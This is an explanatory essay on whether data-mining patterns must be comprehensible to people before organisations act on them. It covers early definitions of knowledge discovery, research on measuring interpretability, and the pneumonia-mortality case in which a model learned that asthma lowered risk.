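# Must data-mining patterns be understood by people before they are acted on?

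## Data mining and its requirement that patterns be understandable

Data mining uses algorithms to search large collections of records for regularities that nobody specified in advance. A retailer looks for goods that customers tend to buy together, an astronomer sorts the faint objects in a sky survey into classes, and a bank looks for what distinguished borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The search returns a pattern, which can be anything from a single if-then rule to a fitted model with thousands of numbers. Organisations mostly want patterns in order to act on them, which means letting a pattern change what happens to a person or a thing, as when it leads them to raise a premium, refuse a loan, or send a letter to one town and not another. The field's early definitions required that people be able to understand the patterns, but they stated the requirement loosely, and much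 of the later disagreement is about how seriously to take it.

Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, a researcher at the telephone company GTE, gave the field its formal name, "knowledge discovery in databases", in 1989, when he organised a workshop on the subject in Detroit. He chose the name to emphasise knowledge. The term "data mining" was already in use, but he later recalled on the website KDnuggets that statisticians used it as a term of abuse. They objected that anyone who searches long enough will find something that looks significant, even in random numbers. A program that tries a million candidate rules on pure noise, and keeps those that would arise by chance only one time in a thousand, will keep about a thousand. Some researchers still reserve "data mining" for the one step in which an algorithm runs over cleaned data, though by 1999 most people treated the two names as synonyms.

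### From records to a rule

Suppose a motor insurer records each driver's age, whether they took a driver-education course, and whether they have caused an accident. An algorithm can test combinations of conditions, count the drivers who meet each one, and keep the combinations where the share of accidents is unusual. In 1992 Piatetsky-Shapiro and two colleagues at GTE gave an example of a pattern it might find: if a driver is under 25 and has taken no driver-education course, then the driver has an at-fault accident, with a likelihood of 0.2 to 0.3.

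The likelihood means that between 20 and 30 of every 100 drivers who fit the description caused an accident, so predicting that every such driver will cause one would be wrong about most of them. The rule can still be worth money to an insurer if the rate for all drivers is lower, say 10 in 100. Readers need that general rate to interpret the likelihood, and the GTE researchers recommended that anyone publishing a controversial pattern about a group give the sample size, the range of likelihood and the rate in the general population together.

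The records that the algorithm searched are its training data. A pattern found in them is useful to the insurer only if it also holds for new cases, such as the drivers who apply for a policy next month. A pattern's reliability is how often its predictions are correct on new cases of the kind it will be used on. Analysts usually estimate it by keeping some records out of the search and checking the pattern against those.

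Predictive models, which are patterns that take the facts of a new case and return a prediction, vary greatly in how easily a person can follow them. *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery*, a 1996 book chapter by Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, uses a toy example of 23 past borrowers, plotted on a chart with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical. A rule such as "if income is below some threshold, expect a default" divides this chart with one straight line. A decision tree applies several such tests in order (is income below the threshold, and if so, is debt above another one?), and each path from the first test to a prediction is itself a rule. A neural network multiplies income and debt by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a curved function, and combines them again into a single output. Its boundary between good and bad risks can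 curve to fit the data.

Even a very small network like this, with two inputs and ten units in the middle, has 41 adjustable numbers. The bank could print all of them, and a loan officer who read them still wouldn't know why one applicant fell on the wrong side of the boundary. Such a pattern is opaque because it is too complex to follow, although nothing in it is secret. Fayyad and colleagues thought that the curved boundary might well be more accurate than the single threshold, but that the threshold had the advantage of fitting into a sentence. They also pointed out that simpler forms can miss some patterns. For example, a decision tree that splits on one field at a time cannot learn from data that two quantities are equal, however many examples it is trained on.

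### The 1992 definition

The GTE researchers defined a pattern formally. Given a set of facts F, a language L, and some measure of certainty C, a pattern is a statement S in L that describes relationships among a subset of the facts with a certainty c, and that is simpler than a list of all the facts in the subset. In the insurance example, the facts are the driver records, the language consists of if-then rules, the subset is the drivers under 25 without a course, and the certainty is the range from 0.2 to 0.3. A table that reproduces the accident history of 40,000 young drivers is perfectly accurate, but it is not a pattern because it is no simpler than the facts it lists.

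The researchers called a pattern "knowledge" if it was certain enough and interesting enough by the user's standards. In their example of a pattern that fails this test, a program might find that everybody with an at-fault accident is over 16. The program had no previous record of this, but an insurance analyst would consider it close to a tautology.

The GTE researchers then listed the characteristics of discovered knowledge, starting with its expression in a high-level language. They wrote that people should be able to understand this expression even if they are not the ones using the knowledge. The researchers had three possible users in mind. For a person, they thought the right form was ordinary language, formal logic or a picture. For another program, such as an expert system (software that applies stored rules to a problem), it was a programming language or a set of declared rules.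 The discovery system could also be its own user, adding its findings to its background knowledge to guide the next search. In that case, the new and old knowledge had to share a format.

It is not obvious why a pattern meant for a program should have to be comprehensible to people. The technology of the time probably explains part of the requirement. The programs that used discovered patterns ran on rules, and the researchers noted that logical rules can be translated into ordinary language when somebody needs to read them, so the requirement was easy to meet. They did not consider "low-level" patterns such as those neural networks produce, which would have been much harder to make comprehensible, and suggested only that a network might one day have to generate explanations from its weights.

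### The 1996 definition, word by word

Four years later, Usama Fayyad and Padhraic Smyth joined Piatetsky-Shapiro in revising the definition, and textbooks and papers went on to quote their version. Their 1996 paper, *The KDD Process for Extracting Useful Knowledge from Volumes of Data*, defines knowledge discovery as a non-trivial process of identifying "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in ...".

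"Non-trivial" excludes plain arithmetic, such as computing the average income of the 23 borrowers, which may be useful but involves no search and so discovers nothing. "Valid" means the pattern holds on new data with some degree of certainty. If the bank raises its income threshold, more good borrowers fall on the "no loan" side and the certainty drops.

"Novel" means new to the system at least, and preferably to the user. This condition is hard to meet. *Are We Really Discovering "Interesting" Knowledge From Data?* (Freitas, 2006), a critical review of the field, cites a search that returned 29,050 rules, of which the user found 220 interesting or unexpected. Another search, of census records, produced highly accurate rules showing that five-year-olds do not work. "Potentially useful" means the pattern could lead to an action with some measurable benefit, such as extra profit for the bank.

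The remaining requirement in the 1996 definition is that patterns be "ultimately understandable". Fayyad and colleagues said the aim was to give people a better grasp of the underlying data, but conceded that understandability is hard to measure and that analysts often substitute a pattern's simplicity. "Ultimately" meant that patterns should be understandable either at once or after some post-processing, which is work done on a pattern after the algorithm has found it, such as drawing it as a graph or turning it into sentences. The 1992 definition had required comprehensibility in the language of the pattern itself. Under the 1996 wording, an algorithm may return something that no one can follow, provided that someone can make it comprehensible later. Fayyad and colleagues also included neural networks, which the earlier text had set aside, among the standard methods, with a warning that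 they can be very difficult to interpret.

The formal version in the book chapter is looser still. Each pattern E found in the facts F has a certainty C(E, F), a simplicity S(E, F) and a usefulness U(E, F). The user picks three thresholds and, on one reading that the chapter offers, counts E as knowledge if

C(E, F) > c, S(E, F) > s and U(E, F) > u.

The user chooses the thresholds, and Fayyad and colleagues say that suitable settings will favour accurate predictors over other patterns. A bank that cares only about defaults can set c high and s at the bottom of its scale. The simplicity condition then excludes almost nothing, but the bank has still followed the definition.

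### Prediction and description

This looseness reflects two different reasons for mining data, prediction and description. Prediction uses some fields of a record to estimate an unknown or future value of another. Description finds patterns from which people can learn about the process that produced the data. In prediction, Fayyad and colleagues wrote, a user "may not care whether the model reflects reality". Their example was a model that combines financial indicators nonlinearly to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, which would satisfy a trader if its forecasts were good. For description, they imagined a model that relates economic and demographic facts to success at school, which a government uses to decide what to change. People read this second model as an account of how things are, and if it is false, the policy built on it is likely to fail.

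Prediction can therefore succeed when nobody understands the pattern, but a description has to be understood because it exists so that somebody learns from it. The 1996 definition, by Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, nevertheless required both to be understandable. Their conference paper of the same year, *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, offers a partial defence. It says that description tends to matter more than prediction in their field, whereas prediction is often the main goal in many applications of machine learning and pattern recognition. It adds that the boundary between the two is not sharp, since a predictive model also describes to the degree that people can understand it. They also thought that most real applications need some of each.

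An insurer can use the young-driver rule to set premiums without knowing whether driver education prevents accidents. Perhaps the course makes people safer, or perhaps the teenagers who skip it drive more or have less cautious parents, and would crash just as often if they took it. The premium is right either way, as long as the association holds. But a legislature that makes the course compulsory because of the rule is assuming that the rule describes what causes accidents, and the rule contains no evidence for that.

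The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A Cochrane review, *School based driver education leads to early licensing*, found no evidence that such courses reduce teenagers' involvement in crashes, and suggested that they may raise it slightly by putting people on the road sooner. A report funded by the US Department of Transportation, *Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety* (2025), concluded that comprehensive training reduces young drivers' serious crashes where licensing law requires it. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025), in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, explain why the question is still open. The encouraging comparisons from Ohio and California did not assign drivers to training at random, and could not account for how much each person drove. The only earlier study to assign learners to behind-the-wheel training at random, from 1983, concluded that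 it did not reduce crashes overall, although a later reanalysis found 13.1% fewer in the first six months after licensing. Walshe and colleagues are now running a trial in Pennsylvania with three groups of 333 learners, and expect to complete it in December 2027. An insurer could have priced policies by the rule all this time. The rule is also plainly worded, which shows that people can fully understand a pattern without knowing its cause.

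Most researchers came to put prediction ahead of understandability, though not immediately. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, reported that data miners seldom used neural networks, because the networks were slow to train and "often produce incomprehensible models". By 2006 Freitas judged that researchers often quoted the 1996 definition, which included understandability, but did not take it very seriously, since the vast majority of papers tried only to maximise accuracy. The IEEE International Conference on Data Mining, one of the field's main meetings, now lists deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and large models among its core areas. Its *Call for Research Track Papers* for 2026 lists "interpretable modeling" as one of several emerging topics the organisers want to encourage.

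### Four ways of acting on a pattern

Whether this matters in practice depends on what happens to a pattern after someone finds it. There are four main possibilities, which differ considerably in how much they leave for a person to understand.

A person can read the pattern and decide whether to act on it. An underwriter reading the young-driver rule sees both conditions and the likelihood, and can set the rule aside for a 24-year-old who has driven an ambulance for three years. For this kind of use, Freitas argues that a doctor should weigh a discovered pattern against existing medical knowledge before recommending surgery.

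A person can also act on a pattern's score without seeing the pattern. For example, the underwriter's screen might show a risk of 27 in 100, and company policy sets the premium for that risk. She still applies the premium, and her name may be on the letter, but she has understood only the number, which would look the same whether it came from a two-line rule or a neural network.

A program can also apply the pattern without anyone taking part in the individual case. Fayyad and colleagues suggested that a bank might use the regions on their loan chart to accept or refuse future applicants automatically. Freitas gives a more harmless example, a machine that recognises the postcode on an envelope and drops the letter into the right pigeonhole. Freitas sees no need for anyone to understand the pattern in that case.

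Finally, another algorithm, called a downstream algorithm, can take the pattern or the score it yields as input. The GTE researchers mentioned one in 1992, the semantic query optimiser, which uses known regularities in a database to answer questions faster. If the rule that everyone with an at-fault accident is over 16 has no exceptions, the optimiser can use it to answer a request for accidents caused by fifteen-year-olds without searching any records. The pattern is useful here, although it was worthless to the insurance analyst. A lender's credit model could similarly take the insurer's accident score as one of its forty inputs. The loan officer would then see a credit rating with no sign that a rule about young drivers had gone into it.

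## What it takes for a pattern to be comprehensible

Calling a pattern comprehensible is vague unless we say who has to understand it, what they have to understand about it, and what they need that understanding for. An underwriter can follow the young-driver rule in a few seconds, but an applicant who has never thought about accident rates may not see how a likelihood of 0.2 to 0.3 leads to her premium. Neither of them can tell from the rule whether skipping the course causes crashes.

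### Who, what and what for

People differ in how well they understand even small patterns. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. The largest trees had 11 leaves, the end points where a tree returns its answer. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all 98 questions. Students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course did as well as experts with doctorates at checking a statement against a tree. But when asked to find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that do not fly, the experts answered 89% of the questions correctly and the students 64%.

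A person might also want to understand different things about a pattern. One is a single output, such as why an applicant's risk came out at 27 in 100. Another is the whole model, meaning what it would return for anybody. An applicant who learns that she pays more because she is 22 and took no driving course understands her own premium, but she still can't say what a 40-year-old with two earlier claims would pay. A regulator might care more about the learning process, and whether the algorithm would arrive at the same model again. A legislature considering compulsory driving courses needs to understand the regularity in the world, namely why young drivers who haven't taken a course crash more often.

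Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three properties that researchers may have in mind when they call a model transparent. One is simulatability, which a model has if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's numbers to the prediction in a reasonable time. The young-driver rule meets this standard easily. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than eleven days without sleep to score one applicant with a network of a million weights. However, a large model can still be quick to trace for a single prediction. A tree with 4,096 leaves may put each case through only twelve yes-or-no tests, even though nobody could take in the whole tree. Lipton concluded that no form of model is inherently comprehensible, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

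A loan officer with a calculator could work through the 41-number network from the loan example in a few minutes, get the right answer, and still not know what made the applicant a bad risk. The network lacks what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires every input, number and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A test in a decision tree such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" has one. So does a weight in a linear model, which is the fixed number of points the model adds for a given fact, but Lipton warns against trusting interpretations of weights too quickly. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably this is because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination can look dangerous in a model that leaves out their vulnerability.

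Lipton's remaining term, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning process. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even for data that nobody has seen yet, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning. None of these properties applies to the regularity in the world. An analyst could do all of a model's arithmetic, name all its parts and prove that its training converges without knowing why the young drivers crash.

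Comprehensibility also depends on what people need to do with a pattern. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, had earlier explained the tasks in their survey with a medical example. A reader might use a tree to classify a patient as likely or unlikely to get cancer, explain which habits a high-risk patient would need to change to end up in the other class, validate a claim about heavy smokers, or discover an exception that the tree contains. With the animal trees, people answered 97.6% of the classifying questions correctly, 96% of the validating ones, 87.7% of the explaining ones and 72.8% of the discovering ones, although the last figure is not strictly comparable because the discovery trees were specially built. An insurer's staff may therefore be able to apply a tree correctly without being able to tell a customer what to change.

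### Michalski's postulate and Michie's three criteria

Ryszard Michalski, one of the founders of rule learning, proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" in 1983. According to Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Michalski considered it crucial that the descriptions a program learns resemble the way people represent knowledge. Michalski and Kaufman (1997) applied the idea to data mining in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*. They wanted descriptions that an expert in the subject could easily understand and interpret, in a form close to what the expert might have produced. In one of their examples, a program that sorts toy robots into classes puts every robot with a square head and a yellow jacket in Class 1, along with the round-headed and octagonal-headed ones that wear red, green or blue.

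They had an expert reader in mind, and they allowed mathematical, statistical and graphical descriptions as well as logical ones. An equation could count as comprehensible if people in the field think in equations, even though most of the public couldn't read it. The postulate restricts the form of a pattern more than its content, so a program can still find regularities that nobody specified, which is the point of data mining. Those regularities can surprise an expert even when they are stated in familiar words.

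Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed three criteria for machine learning in 1988. Under the weak criterion, a program learns if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to state what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach the result to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the data. A network that forecasts exchange rates can meet the weak criterion. A list of 500 rules meets the strong criterion even if nobody can read it, because that criterion concerns only the form of the result.

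In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported what was, to their knowledge, the first test of a program against the ultra-strong criterion. They defined comprehensibility as people's average accuracy on new cases after they had briefly studied a program. Their subjects were 43 cognitive science undergraduates with a good background in logic. The subjects had to learn the relation "grandparent", which the researchers disguised as a relation in an invented chemistry so that nobody would recognise it.

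Twenty-two of the students first tried to work out the rules from examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The 21 who had not found the rules then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions about the relation correctly. After they read the rules produced by the learning program Metagol, their average rose to 5.24. Practice cannot explain most of this gain, because a separate group of 21 who read the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. The starting score looks oddly low, since guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would earn 2.5 on average, so many students had probably given up on some questions. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can use a rule that they could not find themselves.

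However, people may need little insight into what a rule defines to use it correctly. In another experiment in the same paper, 78 students read short programs that defined family relations without naming them. The 50 students who correctly named the grandparent program averaged 6.56 out of 7 on questions about it. The 23 who gave it a wrong name, such as "grandson", still averaged 5.04.

### Secrecy, lack of training, complexity and missing reasons

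In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to understand an algorithm. An organisation may keep the pattern secret, the reader may lack the training to understand code or mathematics, or the pattern may be too complex for anybody to follow. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adds a fourth reason to Burrell's list, which is that people may be able to read a pattern in full but still not make sense of it.

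Secrecy and lack of training are old problems that have little to do with data mining. Bank managers could always refuse a loan without disclosing why, and most people who sign a contract written in legal language struggle to understand it. Selbst and Barocas think two other problems set machine learning apart. One is that a model can be "inscrutable", meaning that its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot inspect them in practice. This is opacity in the sense of complexity, and neither disclosure nor training removes it.

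They trace this complexity to four mathematical properties. In a linear model of loan risk, every extra thousand dollars of debt changes the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model the amount may vary, but more debt always moves the score in the same direction. In a continuous model a small change in debt never makes the score jump. The fourth property is the number of variables, since people can draw a relationship between two or three quantities but not between forty. A single jump can still be easy to follow, like the income threshold in the loan example. Jumps probably become a problem when there are many in places a reader can't predict.

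Selbst and Barocas call a pattern "nonintuitive" if no one can give a sensible account of why it holds. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat for breakfast. The rule could be one line long and easy for anyone to apply, even though no one would know why it worked.

Four imaginary patterns show how these obstacles come apart. The "trained reader" in the table is a statistician with full access to the pattern.

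| Pattern | Can an outsider see it? | Can a trained reader follow one output? | Can a trained reader follow the whole? | Does anyone know a reason for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret three-line rule | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Published network with millions of weights | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Published list of 500 rules | Yes | Yes, with patience | No | For some of the rules |
| Readable rule with no known reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

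If a bank refuses everyone who has missed two payments in the past year but keeps this rule secret, applicants can understand the rule once somebody publishes it. The network's weights are already public, but that doesn't make it comprehensible to applicants. An applicant who took a degree in statistics would understand how such networks work in general, but she still couldn't follow this one.

The list of 500 rules is partly comprehensible, and how much so depends largely on how the rules fit together. In an ordered list, the first rule that matches decides the answer, so rule 312 applies only if none of the 311 rules above it match. If the rules are independent, the reader needs only the one that matches. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 2016. Muggleton and colleagues report that people who had read independent rules were three times as accurate at describing the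 classes in words as people who had read an ordered list, and took less time. Neither arrangement makes it easy to take in all 500 rules. At five seconds a rule, reading them would take over 40 minutes, and the reader would still have to keep track of how they interact.

The breakfast rule is already fully readable, but understanding it requires knowledge about shoppers that no amount of work on the model will supply. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make the same distinction between following a model's structure and connecting it with what is already known about the subject. They consider it fairly common to manage only the first, as when researchers can see which shapes in an image a network responds to but cannot relate those shapes to anything physical. They doubt that anyone can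 manage the second entirely without the first, because people must follow at least some part of a model before they can relate it to a theory.

### Measuring comprehensibility by size

Testing patterns on readers takes time, so researchers mostly count the parts of a pattern instead. For a rule list they count the rules and their conditions, and for a tree they count the leaves or measure the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. An algorithm can compute these numbers while it searches and favour smaller candidates. Some researchers then treat the count as if it were comprehensibility itself. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2013 algorithm whose designers tried to maximise comprehensibility by minimising the number of rules and conditions.

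Description length, a more refined measure, adds the length of the model in bits to the number of bits needed to fill in what the model leaves unexplained. Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom caused an accident. Someone who knows only the overall rate needs about 469 bits to record which drivers caused accidents. Now suppose 200 of the drivers are under 25 and took no course, and 50 of them caused accidents, compared with 50 of the other 800. With the young-driver rule, the same record takes about 432 bits, so the rule is worth having if the insurer can write it down in fewer than 37 bits. A list with one rule per driver saves nothing, for the same reason that it was not a pattern under the 1992 definition.

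Preferring the shortest description is a good defence against patterns that merely memorise the records, but it may not measure comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver is told to take every left turn that doesn't lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. Those directions might be the shortest possible description of the route, but a driver would get lost trying to follow them.

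Some evidence suggests that people understand smaller models better. In 2011 Huysmans and colleagues tested business students on decision tables, trees and rules. The students answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger. But they had no previous experience with any of these formats, and the researchers noted that the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani had complained that no study showed that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. The first part of his complaint no longer holds, but he still seems right that no study shows size is the only factor.

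In Muggleton and colleagues' experiment, students scored lower on the family relation with the shorter definition. Written out in full, "great-grandparent" took eight rules and "ancestor" only four. Averaged over all 78 students, including those who saw shorter versions, the score was about 6.2 out of 7 for great-grandparent and about 4.2 for ancestor. Ancestor is difficult because it is defined in terms of itself, as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. It also came last for every student, so tiredness may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference of two points out of seven.

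Intermediate concepts can also make a model shorter. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of checking whether an odd or an even number of five conditions hold. A flat list needs 16 rules. If the program first defines the answer for two of the conditions, then for three and then for four, it needs only eight. They argue that the structured version is much easier to comprehend, but they knew of no psychological work supporting this. Muggleton and colleagues looked for such an effect by adding the concept "parent" to their programs, and found only a marginal benefit, for the longest program and under the hardest conditions.

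The best predictor of a decision tree's comprehensibility that Piltaver and colleagues found was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a given question. When they compared trees with the same number of leaves and the same branching, greater depth significantly lengthened the time people took on the classifying task in 13 of 18 comparisons, and made the question seem harder in 16 of 18. It did not make people's answers less accurate, probably because the task was so easy that most mistakes were slips.

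A large decision tree can be easy to use if most cases reach a leaf after only a few tests. In a ten-leaf tree arranged as a chain, where half of the remaining cases reach a leaf at each test, the average case needs about two tests. In an evenly balanced tree with eight leaves, every case needs three. The chain is less work for a typical case even though it has more leaves and is three times as deep. Piltaver and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that adds up the weighted depths of the leaves. If each leaf's weight is the share of cases that end there, the chain gets a lower score than the balanced tree, meaning it is easier to use.

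Another approach is to predict readers' understanding directly. In the experiments described in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people learned to use decision trees to identify patients who needed further tests for cancer. The researchers used the results to build a second model that predicts how well people will understand a given tree. When they used this model to help choose trees for a different dataset, on Crohn's disease, people's understanding and their classifications improved significantly. This approach seems more promising than counting leaves because its measure is based on how well people understood the trees they used.

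### Which rules people accept

People can understand a rule and still not believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who were paid seven cents for each of their 2,958 judgments. In the main experiments, the workers saw pairs of rules that an algorithm had learned and said which seemed more plausible. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose these topics because laypeople would understand the rules but couldn't easily judge whether they were correct. In one pair, a short rule classed a mushroom as edible by its odour alone, and a longer rule did so by its broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spores.

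The experiment on length used 1,002 of the judgments, on 158 pairs in which the two rules covered a similar number of cases. If people preferred short rules, length and plausibility should have been negatively correlated. The correlation was close to zero for traffic (0.05) and films (−0.01). It was 0.20 for cities and 0.37 for mushrooms, so people preferred the longer rules there. The mushroom result rests on only ten pairs and may not generalise to other rules, but nothing in the data suggests a preference for short rules.

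Part of the preference for longer rules came from misreading "and". In everyday language, "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so a longer list of conditions can seem to cover more cases when it covers fewer. When the researchers repeated the city and mushroom experiments with workers who had to pass a test on the logical meaning of "and", the preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. However, 31% and 44% of the workers failed the entry quiz, compared with 11% and 13% before, so those who passed may also have been more careful in general.

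The preference for longer rules is partly reasonable. Michalski distinguished between rules that tell one class from others and rules that describe a class's members. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants in a zoo, but someone who wants to know what elephants are would rather hear that they are also heavy, grey and large-eared. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred a method that showed a weight for every symptom, arranged into evidence for and against.

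Readers' prior knowledge also seems to matter. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare models of different sizes. The students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was labour relations, which they knew something about, but preferred smaller ones for the fitting of contact lenses, which they knew little about. The larger models' additional conditions may have given the students more to recognise when they knew the subject, but only added to their reading when they didn't.

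Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts also cared about the direction of each condition in a rule. A medical expert expects a failed memory test to count towards a diagnosis of dementia, but a rule learner may produce a rule in which it counts against one, because that happens to separate the last few patients in the records. The experts were more willing to accept rules without such reversals, so Pazzani and colleagues changed their algorithm to ignore values that usually point to a different diagnosis. This probably removes many accidents of the data. It could also remove the occasional real reversal, and nobody could tell this from the experts' approval of the rules.

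### Comprehensible, plausible, causal and true

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. As an example, they give the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to follow but hard to accept.

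Plausibility is also not a good guide to whether a pattern holds beyond the records it came from. In one of the experiments, the workers saw how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. One rule was right for 52% of 995 films and another for 53% of 55 films. By the usual calculation, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the one-point difference is too small to matter, but the first rule's percentage is much more reliable. Across the 32 pairs, workers favoured rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no detectable difference.

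Comprehensibility is also a poor sign of truth. As Gambhir and colleagues point out, Newton's law of gravity is equally easy to follow whether its constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1. A constant of 1 would overstate every gravitational force by a factor of about 15 billion. Conversely, physicists can simulate the history of the universe from well-established laws and still struggle to explain why a galaxy ended up with its particular shape.

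Selbst and Barocas argue that causes can be just as strange as correlations. They are replying to the many critics who object that data mining finds "mere correlations" and who assume that causal models would make more sense to people. What somebody does on a given afternoon may depend on their mood, their sleep and what they had for lunch, and a correct account of how these combine might satisfy no one's intuition. Selbst and Barocas add that the only advantage of a causal model in such cases would be more reliable predictions. This seems too narrow, because a legislature that wants fewer crashes has to know what effect driving courses have, even if the mechanism is odd.

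Almost any adult can understand the young-driver rule, and most people would find it plausible. The insurer can test whether it is true by checking it against next year's drivers. Studies of driver training have not yet settled whether the course prevents accidents.

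## The argument that understanding is needed to catch wrong patterns

An insurer that checks the young-driver rule against next year's drivers will find out how well it predicts accidents. Many researchers think that this is not enough, and that somebody also has to read a pattern before anyone acts on it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A pattern can fit the records and still be wrong to act on.
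2. Some of these faults do not lower the pattern's accuracy on held-out records, which are the ones analysts keep back for testing.
3. A person who can read the pattern can spot such faults.
4. So a person should read the pattern before anyone acts on it.

Zhou (2005), in *Comprehensibility of Data Mining Algorithms*, argues that data mining exists to aid decisions, and that decision-makers can't use a pattern well if they don't know what it means. Most of them are not data-mining experts, so Zhou wants patterns that ordinary people can follow. Freitas expects that an investor, like a doctor, would hesitate to risk a lot on the output of an opaque program. The computer scientist David Jensen has argued that simple, comprehensible models let analysts diagnose biases and errors, and help them decide what data to collect next.

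Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research takes the firmest position. In a talk on machine learning in healthcare, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical measurements and excellent accuracy on test data. He said a hospital could not safely use it unless a human expert could first understand and edit it. His main evidence is a project he worked on in the 1990s.

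### The pneumonia project

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. American hospitals had admitted more than 900,000 people with pneumonia in 1987, and those with mild cases would have been more comfortable at home. The researchers, from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient had died in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

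One model was a logistic regression, which adds up points for each fact and converts the total into a probability. Another was a neural network with about 600 weights, and another was a set of if-then rules learned by a program. The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, regardless of the model.

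Later papers on the project measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used this measure on the same 14,199 patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it on 2,287 other patients, some of whom had been at home, and predicted severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as deaths.

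| Model | Death in hospital (4,352 test patients) | Death or another dire outcome (686 test patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| If-then rules | – | 0.851 |
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | – |
| Additive model | 0.854 | – |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | – |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are opaque. The additive models are the comprehensible alternative that Caruana and colleagues proposed in 2015. If p is the probability of death, such a model has the form

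log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆),

where each x is one fact about the patient and each f is a curve that the algorithm has fitted to the records. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how many points each year of life adds. The version with pairs also has ten charts for combinations of two facts, such as age and cancer.

In the 1990s the neural network was the team's most accurate model, but they decided not to use it on patients because of a rule they had seen in the rule learner's output. The rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors would expect the opposite, since asthma already makes breathing harder. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of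 them died. A program that used the rule to choose people for home treatment would have taken this care away from patients who needed it.

Nobody could look for the asthma rule among the network's 600 weights, but the team assumed that the network had learned it too. They could have fixed this fault by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about faults they hadn't found. For example, hospitals might also have given pregnant women with pneumonia unusually intensive care, in which case the network might have learned to send pregnant women home. The team therefore went ahead only with comprehensible models such as the logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the team could correct this by changing a single negative weight to zero or a positive number.

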